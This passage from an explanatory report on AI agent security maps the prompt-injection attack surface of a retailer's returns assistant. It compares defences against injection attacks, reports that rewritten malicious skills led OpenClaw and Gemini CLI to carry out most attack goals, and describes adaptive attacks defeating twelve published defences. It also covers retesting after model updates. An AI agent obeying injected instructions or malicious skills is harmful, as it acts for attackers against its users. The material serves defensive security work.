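|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 41.2% | 69.7% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool result | 86.5% | 17.4% | 65.2% |
| Mark tool results with delimiters | 81.0% | 36.4% | 67.6% |
| Stop if a classifier detects an injection | 50.4% | 5.2% | 21.6% |
| Choose the permitted tools before starting | 81.7% | 12.8% | 17.4% |

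Repeating the user's request looks like a good defence when tested with the simpler tool, but it is nearly useless against VeriGrey. Choosing the tools in advance worked best of the four defences and is the only one that removes edges from the graph. It would help the returns assistant less, since most of its conversations need the refund tool.

The first column is the right one for judging how much a defence reduces task completion. Completion scores during an attack are harder to interpret. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that AgentDojo sometimes replaces information the user's task requires, such as the contents of a bill, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attack.

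VeriGrey also worked on real products. In Google's Gemini CLI, it achieved nine of ten goals, compared with six for the simpler tool. OpenClaw carried out only one of the ten original malicious skills, whichever of the three tested models it used. After VeriGrey rewrote the skills, OpenClaw carried out eight with GPT-5.2 and more with the other two models. A retailer that tested only the original skills would have concluded that OpenClaw was fairly safe.

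Human attackers can do better still. Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences. Reported attack success rates had originally been near zero for most of the defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, and 500 people competing for a $20,000 prize defeated all 12.

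The retailer should therefore keep an edge if only a filter or a model's training blocks it. It can give the edge a low probability and record the date and method of the test that produced the figure. It should remove an edge only when the code makes the route impossible, for example when the mail function can send only to the address on the customer's account.

### When to reopen the map

Each part of the graph can go out of date for a different reason.

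| Change | Effect on the graph | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | A new action, and usually a new source of text | The search for reachable actions, for every attacker |
| A new data source | New writers, and new edges into the context | The trace back to its authors, and the marker test |
| A model update | The same edges with different probabilities | The attack tests |
| A new prompt or setting | Different features count in an input's favour | The attack tests, and captures of the context |
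| A higher refund limit | The same paths with more damage | The ranking |

Adding a new tool has the widest effect. The inventory has 20 inputs and five actions, or 100 pairs to consider. If the retailer adds a web search, there are 21 inputs and six actions, or 126 pairs. SAP's service grew similarly over three versions. The developers reduced the attack surface by moving one public interface behind an internal one, but they also added features, and the total score still rose by 13 percent. Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing built their measuring tool into the programmers' editor so that developers could check a feature's effect before adding it.

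A model update is easier to overlook because the graph looks the same afterwards. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend running automatic tests before each release and blocking it if, for example, the success rate of any type of attack has risen by more than 2 percentage points. They also suggest about 100 trials for each type, which is too few to apply that rule. If the true rate is 5 percent, chance alone typically moves a result from 100 trials by about 2 points. The retailer would need roughly 2,200 trials of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 7 percent at the usual level of statistical significance. With a smaller budget, it should test the most damaging paths thoroughly and accept that it will miss small changes elsewhere.

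### If every token is an input

A sceptic could argue that mapping these influences is futile. A language model receives one long sequence of tokens, any of which may change its output, so a map showing that everything affects everything would be trivial. Listing every possible text would never end because, as Willison notes, there are endless ways to phrase a malicious instruction.

Inside one model call, an engineer has to assume that every segment of the input can affect every output, so drawing those connections in more detail would add nothing. The map instead lists who can write to each segment and what the code will do with the model's output, and both lists are short enough to check. Because it doesn't list the texts themselves, the product name has the same row whether the seller uses it to describe a lamp or to attack the assistant. The retailer can also change either end of the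 graph, by keeping product names out of the context or by having staff approve refunds, without knowing how the model treats a particular phrase.

A stronger objection is that the map is never finished. Manadhata and colleagues report that an earlier study counted only 14 kinds of Linux feature that attackers had used before, because listing every action and resource was impractical. The study still ranked versions of Linux in the order that people expected. The returns assistant is far smaller than Linux, but some of its rows stand for groups whose members nobody can list, such as the people who wrote the model's training data.

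How much a map helps also depends on the product. The returns assistant reads from a limited number of places, so it is worth tracing who can write to them. For an agent that browses the whole web, anyone can write to nearly every source, so the useful part of the map is the list of actions the agent can take.
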